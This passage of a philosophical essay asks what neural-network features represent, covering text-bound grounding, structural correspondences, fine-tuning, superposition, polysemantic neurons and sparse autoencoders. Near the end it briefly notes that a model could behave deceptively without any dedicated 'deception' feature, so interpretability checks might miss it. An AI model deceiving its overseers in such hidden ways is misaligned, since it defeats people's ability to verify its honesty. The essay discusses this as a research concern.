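A *text-bound* model is one whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text, so it lacks even the direct link to an object that a photograph of an iPod provides. Suppose such a model has a latent that fires on "Paris", "Lagos" and "the place that elected her mayor", and a researcher labels it "city". Cities have influenced this latent, but only through what people wrote about them, which reaches the model as tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes.

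The latent could represent cities, a group of words ("city" and the names of cities), or a pattern in how people use words, such as a tendency to follow "the mayor of". This is the distality problem with a longer causal chain, because people's perceptions, beliefs and choice of words come between the city and the feature.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument against the first answer in 2020. Williams (2025) retells their thought experiment in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to occur together and remembers them. One day it breaks the connection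 and starts answering one of the castaways, imitating what the other would have sent. When the castaway sends a message about coconuts, the octopus has no way to connect the signal with a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the message means. They think a language model with access only to text is in the same position.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to give itself away if the castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models now often give plausible answers to questions like this. In their version of the story, the castaways might never notice the switch. Bad answers would then no longer support the intuition that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, though good answers don't refute it either.

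Bender and Koller were asking about understanding, and a feature might represent coconuts even in a system that understands nothing. But one can argue similarly that a state represents only things it has the right causal connection to, and that nothing in the octopus has such a connection to coconuts. The obvious reply is that the octopus is connected to coconuts indirectly, since the castaways mention them partly because there are coconuts on the islands. Williams doubts this is enough, because people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so a word often appears when the thing it refers to isn't there.

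Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that we rely on indirect connections too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned about it from others. This shows that a thought can be about something the thinker has never encountered, but not that *all* of someone's thoughts could be like that. People who have never seen uranium have at least handled other metals. In a later Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case.

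### Colours, places and dates

Some researchers have responded to the octopus by pointing to structure. A *structural correspondence* is a way of matching internal states with things in the world so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections among the cells mirrors the layout of the places. The relations needn't be of the same kind on both sides. If $v(a)$ is a model's activation for the name of colour $a$, a perfect correspondence for similarity would mean that whenever $a$ is more similar to $b$ than to $c$,

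$$\lVert v(a)-v(b)\rVert < \lVert v(a)-v(c)\rVert .$$

Real correspondences are only approximate. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues gave three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the activations with CIELAB, which gives each colour three coordinates based on how it looks. Similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

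Gurnee and Tegmark found something similar for places and dates in the models Llama 2 and Pythia. Using linear probes, they could predict where a landmark was, or when an event happened, from the activations at certain layers. Along one direction, the activations for events were ordered by date.

Researchers have also found matches between language models and vision models. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study in which Li and colleagues compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images. The team could learn accurate linear mappings from one kind of activation space to the other, and larger models matched better. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the two groups of models had no data in common.

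But we can explain these matches without supposing that the language models represent colours or places. People use "violet" and "purple" in similar sentences because the colours are similar, so a model that represents only how people use colour words will also have activations that match the colours. Likewise, people use the names of neighbouring towns in similar sentences because the towns are close together. Structural correspondences are also so easy to find that philosophers rarely take one to be enough for representation. We need a further reason to think the activations represent the colours rather than the words.

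### Williams's two tests

The further reason, according to Williams, has to be that the system exploits the correspondence. This involves two tests.

**Causal sensitivity** requires that the relations among the internal states affect later processing. Neurons might vary slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match the heights of the mountains in Peru. Nothing in the brain responds to the shade of a neuron, so the shades don't represent the mountains.

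The best evidence that language models pass this test comes from a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They gave models a question about the capital of France with the answer "Paris", followed by the same question about Poland. In certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations. Without that step its answer would have been "Poland", and with it the answer was "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other prompts. With two invented coordinates, the step might look like this:

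| Country | Activation before | Vector added | Activation after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | (2, 1) | (0, 4) | (2, 5) | Warsaw |
| China | (6, 1) | (0, 4) | (6, 5) | Beijing |
| Somalia | (9, 1) | (0, 4) | (9, 5) | Mogadishu |

The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often raised the capital in the model's ranking of possible answers without making it the top one. The failure rate was lower for some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. Still, the results suggest that a relation between activations, here the step from a country to its capital, can help determine the output.

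**Success relevance.** The match with the world also has to help explain why the system succeeds. By chance, distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its own states, the asteroids don't help explain how the frog catches flies.

This second test is harder for a model trained only on text, because it isn't clear what counts as success. The vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" matches both a relation between a country and a city and a relation between two words that often occur together.

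### Poland moves its capital

Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while few people hear about it and most go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that nobody has retrained also answers "Warsaw". If its task is to name the capital, the answer is now wrong. If its task is to predict what people write, the answer is still right. This is Williams's example, and it becomes more useful if we add a later stage, when the news has spread but most of the existing text is old:

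| Stage | The capital | What people believe | What most text says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| After the move, before the news spreads | Kraków | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| After the news spreads | Kraków | Kraków | Warsaw |

Each column is a possible standard of success, and before the move they all give the same result. Williams, following Shea, chooses between them by looking at the history that stabilised the system's behaviour.

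Developers usually begin with *pre-training*, in which the model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. Suppose that 90% of the relevant sentences give Warsaw as the capital and 10% give Kraków. If the model assigns "Warsaw" the probability $q$ and "Kraków" the rest, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q).$$

This loss is lowest at $q = 0.9$, whichever city is really the capital. It would be about 0.33 there, and about 2.08 for a model that gave Kraków a probability of 90%. Pre-training therefore uses the last column as its standard.

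Developers then often fine-tune the model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams argues that this changes the model's task. Reviewers might judge answers by how helpful, honest and harmless they are, so training can discourage a false answer because it is false, not just because people would be unlikely to write it.

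A model's overall task doesn't determine what each of its parts represents. A model that has only been pre-trained might still represent the real capitals of countries as a step towards predicting text. For example, to continue a story about someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then change it to a wrong one.

Williams proposes an experiment for cases like this. People often mention Australia together with Sydney, and Nigeria together with Lagos, though neither city is the capital. Researchers could adjust the activations in one layer to match either the real capitals or the common word pairs more closely, and see which adjustment helps the model more. For a model with no fine-tuning, an adjustment would help if it made the model predict text more accurately, even when the text is false.

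In 2023 Chen and colleagues did part of this with two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. So the models seem to use these states to answer questions about places. But the experiment had no comparison with word pairs, and it scored answers by whether they were true, which on Williams's account is the wrong standard for models trained only to predict text.

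### Facts or the raters' beliefs?

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident than Williams that models trained only on text can represent the world. Drawing on theories of function, they say an internal state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through many intermediate steps, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Text can provide information about cities, for example, because people who live among them wrote it. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy can provide the selection, because the accuracy of an answer depends on how the world is.

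They make a more tentative case for pre-training alone. In some limited domains, the most efficient way to predict the text is to track whatever produced it. The Othello model is a plausible example, because which moves are legal depends on where the stones are.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has content, since models are already impressive beforehand. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content and being impressive are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states with content. That seems right, but individual features raise a further problem, because RLHF scores whole answers. The "city" latent probably existed before fine-tuning and may have barely changed. Fine-tuning gave it a new function only if it preserved the latent *because*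 the latent helped the model give true answers about cities, and the model's overall accuracy doesn't show that.

Their view also implies that two identical networks can differ in what they represent. Suppose that, by coincidence, pre-training alone produces a model with exactly the same parameters as a fine-tuned one. The two models would respond identically to every input, but the pre-trained model would lack any content that depends on fine-tuning. If this is correct, then however thoroughly researchers study a network, they can't find out what its features represent without also knowing how it was trained.

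*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the same kind of theory but reaches a different answer. It argues that after pre-training, features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. In the Polish example, a rater who hasn't heard about the move will prefer "Warsaw", so the feedback matches the middle column of the table. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that nothing guarantees a model's states will keep matching the world, because people can alter the training text and the ratings as they like.

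One reply is that the raters' beliefs have causes too. They believe that Paris is the capital of France because it is, and the same fact explains what is printed in atlases and newspapers. Artiga's rule favours the property that best explains why the others occur together, so here it favours the fact over the belief. This works well for France. But if most raters wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, we face the same choice as with the foxes that people mislabelled as cats. "What people think is the capital" fits all of the ratings, while "the capital" fits only most of them.

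If shared mistakes are rare and scattered, the facts still explain nearly all of the training signal, so it seems reasonable to say that the feature represents capitals. If raters are systematically wrong about a subject, the features for that subject more plausibly represent what people believe. Researchers could look for such subjects by comparing ratings with independent sources.

The ICML paper also argues that a system can have competence relevant to the world, including understanding, without having states directed at the world. If so, a model's good answers about cities are weaker evidence than they seem for labeling one of its features "city".

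### A map of Earth on Mars

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to applying theories of function to language models at all. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world its states represent also selects them. Training selects a language model for producing suitable text, and the model's connection to the world derives from the raters' own. Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, because it stops responding when the fly is removed. Past fires helped shape a model's states for "fire", but those states don't vary with any fire burning now.

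To illustrate the difference, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. There, "outside" means a deadly vacuum, and the settlers soon adapt their language. The model keeps suggesting stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

The example shows that the model doesn't track Mars. But a map of Earth is still a map of Earth when someone takes it to Mars, a comparison Cojocariu also uses. If the model's states represent conditions on Earth, we would expect its advice to be good on Earth and deadly on Mars. Coupling also can't be necessary for all representation, since our thoughts about Napoleon don't vary with anything he is doing now.

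Cojocariu also denies that a photograph of a cat refers to the cat, and calls the photograph a mere trace. Stampe's example of a photograph of Judy suggests otherwise, at least for representation in a broad sense, because the photograph is of Judy and not of her twin.

The disagreement is probably less about these examples than about what counts as a connection with the world. For Cojocariu, organisms form this connection by experiencing things that matter to them, before they have any words. Models confined to text clearly lack it. But most theories of content don't require it, and if Cojocariu is right, no test in language can distinguish a system that has this connection from one that is just very good with words.

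### Can a model inherit reference?

Perhaps the model doesn't need its own connection to coconuts, because the word "coconut" already has one. According to the causal theory of reference, associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone first names a person or thing, and later speakers pick up the name from earlier ones. This is how we can refer to people we have never met. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that language models can inherit reference from their training data in much the same way, both for names and for many general terms. If Koch is right, the octopus example is a poor test of reference, because it assumes that to refer to coconuts with a word, one must be able to connect the word with coconuts oneself.

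But the causal theory usually requires an intention to use the name as earlier speakers did, and Koch assumes that language models have no mental states like ours. Koch considers a weaker version, which requires only that the speaker not intend to use the name *differently*. A model without intentions automatically meets that condition. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds this version too weak. If someone who had been using the name "Barack Obama" told us that she had no intention of referring to anybody, we would start to doubt that she had been referring to Obama.

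Green offers a simpler argument. Someone who doesn't know what the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" means can still produce it with some sensitivity to its grammar, and "mbwa" will still refer to dogs. If dust happened to settle into the same letters, it wouldn't form words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this one also covers words such as "all" and "not", which don't seem to refer to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, because they think literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have.

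This debate is about the words in the output, so it doesn't matter much here who is right. In Green's example, "mbwa" refers to dogs although the speaker may have no idea that it does. Similarly, a model's sentence "Paris is a city" could be true of Paris even if the features that produced it represent only words. A theory of inherited reference would need an extra step to get from the word "city" to the content of the "city" latent.

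### Running code and checking answers

Human ratings aren't the only kind of feedback. Developers can also compare a model's answer with a stored solution, let it consult an outside source, or run the code it writes and reward it if the code works. These methods differ in what the reward directly depends on, as we can see by returning to Poland just after the move:

| Feedback | What the reward directly depends on | Answer it favours |
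|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | what people wrote | Warsaw |
| Human ratings | what the raters believe | Warsaw |
| Stored answers | what the answer key says | Warsaw, until someone corrects it |
| Checking a current official register | what the register says | Kraków |

If an answer key only records what its writer believed, training a model against it may tie the model's features no more closely to the world than training on human ratings does. But when a model is rewarded for code that runs, a crash lowers the reward whatever anyone believes about the program. A feature that fires when code is about to divide by zero could survive this training because dividing by zero really does make programs fail. This is a problem for the claim that fine-tuning redirects features towards human beliefs, at least for features that concern programs.

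More than one content could still fit the same feature. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, and the developers test it only on the pairs (2, 5) and (3, 5). A program that always returns 5 will pass. Training would reward it as much as a correct program, so a feature that seems to represent "this code is correct" might instead represent "this code will pass the tests". With more varied tests, more incorrect programs would fail, but the reward would still depend directly on the tests.

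A model that can run code while it works also has something like the coupling that Cojocariu finds missing. Changing the program changes the error message, which changes the model's activations, much as removing the fly changes the frog's neural activity. The message arrives as tokens, so we can still ask whether a feature represents the error or the message. None of this makes the "city" latent represent cities, because a reward for working code needn't depend on anything about cities.

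Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that merely attaching a tool to a model after training doesn't change the contents of its features. Their example is SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks instructions into simple steps. Nobody trained that language model on whether the robot succeeded, so it gained no new connection to the world from having a body. In a later post, they contrast SayCan with newer robotic systems such as Gemini Robotics, in which training links what the system perceives to successful action. At least some of those systems' internal states persist because they help produce the right results in the world.

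Tools also make it less clear what the vehicle is. A model that always looks up capitals before answering would say "Kraków" after the move, although its own parameters would still favour "Warsaw". The model and search tool together would track Poland's capital, but the feature inside the model would not. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts of such a system may get their contents in different ways.

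They also suggest that these contents may not match human concepts at all. A model trained by several of these methods might have a feature for something like "place name that would be acceptable here". Before the move, that description would apply equally well to the real capital, the city people believe is the capital and the city they usually write about, and nothing in training would have made the feature distinguish between them.

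## What does a neuron represent when it responds to unrelated things?

The features discussed so far respond to obviously related things, such as cats and drawings of cats, but many single neurons respond to things with no obvious connection. The InceptionV1 neuron mentioned earlier, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

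Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, tested whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting something they have in common. They used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtler pattern that they shared.

This is decent evidence, but whether things seem unrelated depends partly on which concepts we have. Someone who had never heard of prime numbers might think a neuron that fires on 2, 19 and 101 was responding to unrelated things. A neuron can also respond to several kinds of input without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. Those neurons have an obvious content, "dog head", while the cat-and-car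 neuron has no obvious content.

### Cat-or-car, ambiguous, or only part of a vehicle?

The neuron might represent *cat or car*. Its firing would then be accurate in response to either and inaccurate in response to a badger. But it is hard to see what the network would gain from such a neuron, since a network that has to tell cats from cars can't do so with a signal that means either.

The neuron might instead be ambiguous, like the word "bank". The word has one meaning on each occasion, usually clear from context, so "I'll meet you at the bank" doesn't mean "I'll meet you at the financial institution or the riverside". *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) fits this idea well, since it splits polysemantic neurons into purer features by identifying the circuits behind them. If one circuit makes the neuron fire on cats and another makes it fire on cars, a researcher can check which circuit was active. Later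 layers receive only the neuron's value, with no record of what produced it, so only the other active neurons can settle which meaning applies. It then seems more natural to assign the content to the whole combination of neurons.

That suggests the neuron may not be a vehicle at all. The letter "c" is part of both "cat" and "car", but it doesn't mean "cat or car", and it isn't ambiguous between them. Similarly, the neuron could be part of two patterns of activity, one for cats and one for cars, without representing anything itself.

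Another part of InceptionV1 supports this interpretation. One layer has a neuron for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues think this saves neurons for more important tasks, and that later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together. "Dog or car" may describe what makes each of these neurons fire, but it leaves out the distinction between dogs and cars, which the layer as a whole preserves.

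### Five properties in two dimensions

To study superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each number $x_i$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly some property is present in an imaginary input. (They call these properties "features".) The network multiplies the list by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter list, $h = Wx$, and then reconstructs the original:

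$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores property $i$. The biases in $b$ are constants that raise or lower each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, giving more weight to more important properties.

The number of properties the network stores depends on their *sparsity*, the probability that a given property is absent. In one experiment the network had to compress five properties into two dimensions. When all five were always present to some degree, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stores more properties than it has dimensions.

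Sparsity matters because overlapping directions interfere most when several properties are present at once. With five independent properties, 81% of inputs have at least two of them if each is present half the time, but only 8% do if each is present a tenth of the time. A rare property may also have no direction of its own. In toy models with 1,000 properties, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent properties tended to be better represented, and that nearly every property's direction had a length close to either 1 or 0, where 0 means the property isn't represented.

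Suppose the five properties are cat, car, tree, boat and lamp, in that order around a regular pentagon, and that each direction has length one. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a cat at full strength produces a score of

$$\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$$

along the car direction, although there is no car. Directions two corners apart are separated by 144 degrees and have an overlap of about −0.81. With a bias of −0.31, the network would give these results:

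| Direction | Cat alone: score | Cat alone: output | Cat and tree: score | Cat and tree: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Car | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Tree | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Boat | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only a cat is present, the bias cancels the interference on the car and lamp directions, and the ReLU removes the negative scores. The cat's output is 0.69 when it should be 1. The network can correct this by making every direction about 20% longer and lowering the bias to −0.45, but this removes faint cats along with the interference, so a cat with a strength of 0.3 would produce an output of zero.

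When a cat and a tree are both present, the network outputs a car and neither a cat nor a tree. The cat and tree directions add up to 0.62 times the car direction, so the compressed layer is in the same state as it would be for a car of strength 0.62, and the two cases can't be distinguished from this layer alone. If two properties have opposite directions, they cancel out at equal strength and leave the layer as it would be if neither were present.

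Some combinations cause no trouble. If a cat and a car are both at full strength, the same bias leaves each at 1.00 and everything else at zero. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to store properties that occur together at right angles, or side by side if there isn't enough room, and to use opposite directions for properties that never occur together. Training therefore makes the worst confusions less common, though an unusual combination could still produce them.

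### Is interference a mistake?

Elhage and colleagues treat interference as noise. Whether it is also misrepresentation seems to depend on what later layers do with it. In the first example, the cat produces a score of 0.31 along the car direction, but the bias and the ReLU remove this interference before it affects anything else. There is therefore little reason to call it a mistake, although a researcher who measured the score might conclude that the network had detected something slightly like a car.

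The case of the cat and the tree is different because the false car signal passes the threshold. Later layers would process it like any other weak car signal, even though there is no car. If the car direction represents cars, this is misrepresentation.

We could avoid that conclusion by saying that the direction represents "car, or cat with tree". This is the disjunction problem again, but in the toy model we have a good reason to reject the broader content, which is that training works against the extra responses. When only one property is present, at full strength, the part of the loss that comes from interference is

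$$\sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2,$$

where $I_j$ is the importance of property $j$. This increases whenever property $i$ registers on direction $j$ strongly enough to pass the threshold. The loss also penalises the false car, since the correct output there is zero. Interference persists because getting rid of it would mean storing fewer properties. On a theory of function it is a side effect, like the sound of a heartbeat.

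This argument is weaker for real networks. The toy model is trained to restore a list of correct values, whereas a language model's training penalises interference only if it makes the predictions worse, and interference may sometimes improve them. For example, if fur and pointed ears usually occur together, slight activity along the "pointed ears" direction when fur is present is often a good guess, and training might preserve it.

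A network may even merge two correlated properties. When a toy model has room for only one of the properties $a$ and $b$, it stores their combination, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and discards the difference between them. If $a$ is fur and $b$ is ears, the resulting direction more naturally represents a blend of the two, because it would be arbitrary to say that it represents one and that the other interferes with it.

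### Do later layers determine the vehicle?

A neuron in the next layer multiplies each activation it receives by a weight and adds up the results. This is the same calculation as finding a score along a direction. The cat-and-car neuron contributes one term to that sum, but the later neuron responds to the total. If content depends on what later layers use, as Millikan's theory suggests, the direction seems to be the vehicle of that content, and the cat-and-car neuron is only a part of it.

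*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) provides some experimental support for this. They trained pairs of toy models that differed only in their random starting weights. Each model had 64 properties to store in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two models in a pair stored many of the same properties but distributed them differently across their neurons, and almost every neuron's best match in the other model had a correlation below 0.5. With 16 or 32 neurons, the models looked much more alike when compared by their SAE latents instead of their neurons. If different starting weights would have put cats and lamps on the same neuron instead of cats and cars, "cat or car" is unlikely to be an important part of how the network works.

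However, the argument from later layers doesn't always identify a single direction. The toy model stores and restores each property along the same direction, a design Elhage and colleagues chose partly to avoid ambiguity about which direction corresponds to which property. Ordinary networks have separate weights for the two steps, so two later neurons might respond to cats along different directions. One might use the direction that stores cats, while the other subtracts a little of the car direction to reduce interference.

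How later layers respond also depends on how strong the activity is. Black, Sharkey and colleagues point out that in superposition some directions must be polysemantic, and that thresholds help to distinguish their meanings. In their example, one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, a later car neuron can fire while neurons for the other four things stay below their thresholds.

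But if we double all the activations, some of those neurons may cross their thresholds too, and the next layer will then respond differently to the same direction. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They propose describing a network by the regions of activation space within which every later neuron stays on the same side of its threshold. A direction keeps the same interpretation within such a region, but may have a different one in another region. They also found that many directions were consistent across regions, so directions are still useful, but interpreting them at extreme activations requires care.

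When properties occur together, reading a direction may not be enough to tell which ones are present. In the pentagon example, a cat with a tree produces the same state as a weak car, so later layers can't distinguish the two. We can still say that the state represents a car because later layers use it that way, but we can't base that claim on their having identified the right cause.

Even when later layers determine what the vehicle is, they may not determine its content. The toy model avoids this difficulty because the experimenters stipulated what each property was. In a real network, a later neuron that reads the cat direction receives a number, which could be the same for a cat and a fox. So treating directions rather than neurons as the vehicles may rule out "cat or car" but leave "cat", "cat or fox" and "cat-shaped thing" as candidates.

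Elhage and colleagues offer a way to choose. They find it natural to count cat and car as two features and "cat + car" as a mixture. Their working definition of a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. A larger InceptionV1 would probably have separate neurons for cats and cars, but it is much less clear whether it would have one for cats, one for cats and foxes together, or one for each breed of cat. They admit that the definition is slightly circular. It also makes a feature's content in one network depend on what would happen in another.

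### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe in neurons, but a layer can have either without the other.

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores cats along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and cars along (−0.6, 0.8). The second neuron is polysemantic, since its value is 0.6 for a cat and 0.8 for a car. But the layer stores only two properties in two dimensions, and their directions are at right angles, so a cat scores zero along the car direction and the two don't interfere. Rotating the axes gives one coordinate for cats and one for cars. In superposition, no rotation can give every property its own coordinate, because there are more directions than axes.

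Superposition can also occur in a layer that has no neurons in the relevant sense, and so no polysemantic ones. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can store more properties than it has dimensions. We could scramble the coordinates of every embedding in the same reversible way and adjust the next set of weights to undo the scrambling, and the model would behave exactly as before. The individual coordinates are therefore no more significant than any other direction. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something makes the coordinates significant, such as a ReLU that acts on each one separately.

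Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found polysemantic neurons in a trained network that had enough neurons to avoid them. The researchers grouped the network's 16 on-or-off inputs into eight pairs and trained it to output "true" if both inputs in any pair were on. Its hidden layer had 16 neurons, so each pair could have had its own. Instead, the pairs shared neurons, and one neuron responded to four pairs.

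### Codes instead of directions

Adler and colleagues explain these neurons with a theory they call *feature channel coding*. Each pair has a code, which is a set of neurons to which both of its inputs have positive connections. The code for inputs 3 and 11, for example, consists of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each of these neurons calculates roughly

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_{11} - b),$$

where $b$ is large enough that the result is clearly positive only when both inputs are on. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, and their codes share only neurons 0 and 4. Turning both of them on therefore produces a much weaker signal, and another neuron, which counts against "true", offsets it.

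The theory gives another reason to doubt that a polysemantic neuron has a disjunctive content. Neuron 4 responds to four pairs, which involve eight inputs. There are 28 ways to choose two of those inputs, and if the neuron's weights are about equal, it will respond similarly to all 28. Only four of them are real pairs, so if the neuron represented "at least one of these four pairs is on", it would misrepresent the other 24. The network can still give the right answer, because the answer always depends on the whole code rather than on neuron 4 alone.

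On this account the vehicle is a set of neurons, which researchers can find from the signs of the weights without recording activations or training an SAE. For networks of this kind, Adler and colleagues could nearly always work out the pairs from the weights, provided the network had enough training data to learn the task well. They suggest that overlapping codes appear even when there is room for separate neurons because there are many more ways to arrange them, so training is more likely to arrive at one. They would like more evidence or a proof of this.

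Feature channel coding differs from the superposition account mainly in its explanation of why neurons are polysemantic and how networks compute with what they store. The two are compatible as descriptions of storage, as Adler and colleagues accept, because codes that share few neurons also produce nearly perpendicular directions. So far the evidence comes from small networks, most of which evaluate logical formulas, and we don't know whether a large vision model has anything like a code for cats. The theory also doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because we can tell from the weights that the network combines inputs 3 and 11, but not what either input is about.

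### Does every direction have one simple content?

Many researchers in this area hope that even when a network's neurons are confusing, its directions are easy to interpret. The strongest version of this view, sometimes called the *strong feature hypothesis*, is that a network computes everything using directions, and that each direction has one simple content that people can understand. There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but that doesn't establish the strong hypothesis, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

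It isn't clear what makes a content simple. Even "dog", which seems simple, covers greyhounds and poodles, so we might wonder whether "greyhound" is simpler. Some directions may also have a precise role that can't be described simply in terms of inputs or outputs. If a direction counted how many times a step had been repeated, as variables often do in computer programs, the inputs that activated it most strongly might be about many different subjects. A researcher who looked only at those inputs would probably call the direction polysemantic, even though it had only one role.

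Different circuits might also use the same direction for different purposes. Suppose a direction fires most strongly on the names of sports teams, and one circuit uses it to choose between "is" and "are". We might label the direction "sports team" based on its strongest examples, or "plural" based on its role in that circuit. But the model may also use it for sports teams elsewhere, and then neither label would be right for the whole network.

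A more fundamental objection is that a system can know something without having a separate internal state that represents it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. If a network could move a knight correctly in chess only by using an internal statement of the rule, it would also need a way to apply that statement. If that required another statement, the process would never end, so at some point the network must simply work in a way that produces legal moves. Similarly, a chess program may choose a move because it has searched thousands of possible continuations. It needs some state that records the chosen move, but it may have no state that represents why that move was better.

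These objections limit what we can conclude from a list of features, though they don't show that the cat direction lacks a content, or even that its content is complicated. A model might behave deceptively because of the way many of its parts work together, without any direction that represents deception, so the absence of a "deception" feature wouldn't show that the model was honest. And when a direction responds to several apparently unrelated things, we can't assume that it is a mixture of simpler directions that nobody has separated yet.

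## Is there one correct way to divide a network into features?

Researchers train SAEs partly to separate the mixtures they find in single neurons. But two SAEs can divide the same activations into different directions, which gives us different vehicles of content to ask about. Before we can decide whether the cat feature represents cats or cats-or-foxes, we need some reason to think the network has a cat feature, and that the feature isn't just one convenient way to describe the network's activations.

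### What SAE training rewards

A common form of the loss that an SAE minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations $x$, $f_i(x)$ is the activity of latent $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily activity counts compared with poor reconstruction. Some SAEs limit the number of active latents directly instead. Neither version of the loss takes any account of what the latents mean or how the network's later layers use the activations.

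Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example of how the sparsity penalty can mislead us. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each along its own direction. A small SAE might learn six latents, so that a blue square activates both "blue" and "square". A larger one might learn nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only "blue square". If the directions are at right angles and each property has a strength of 1, both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. But the total activity is 2 in the small SAE and about 1.41 in the large one, because the combined direction is the diagonal of a square. Since the loss penalises total activity, it favours the nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

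### Two seeds, two dictionaries

SAEs of the same size can also divide a network into different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

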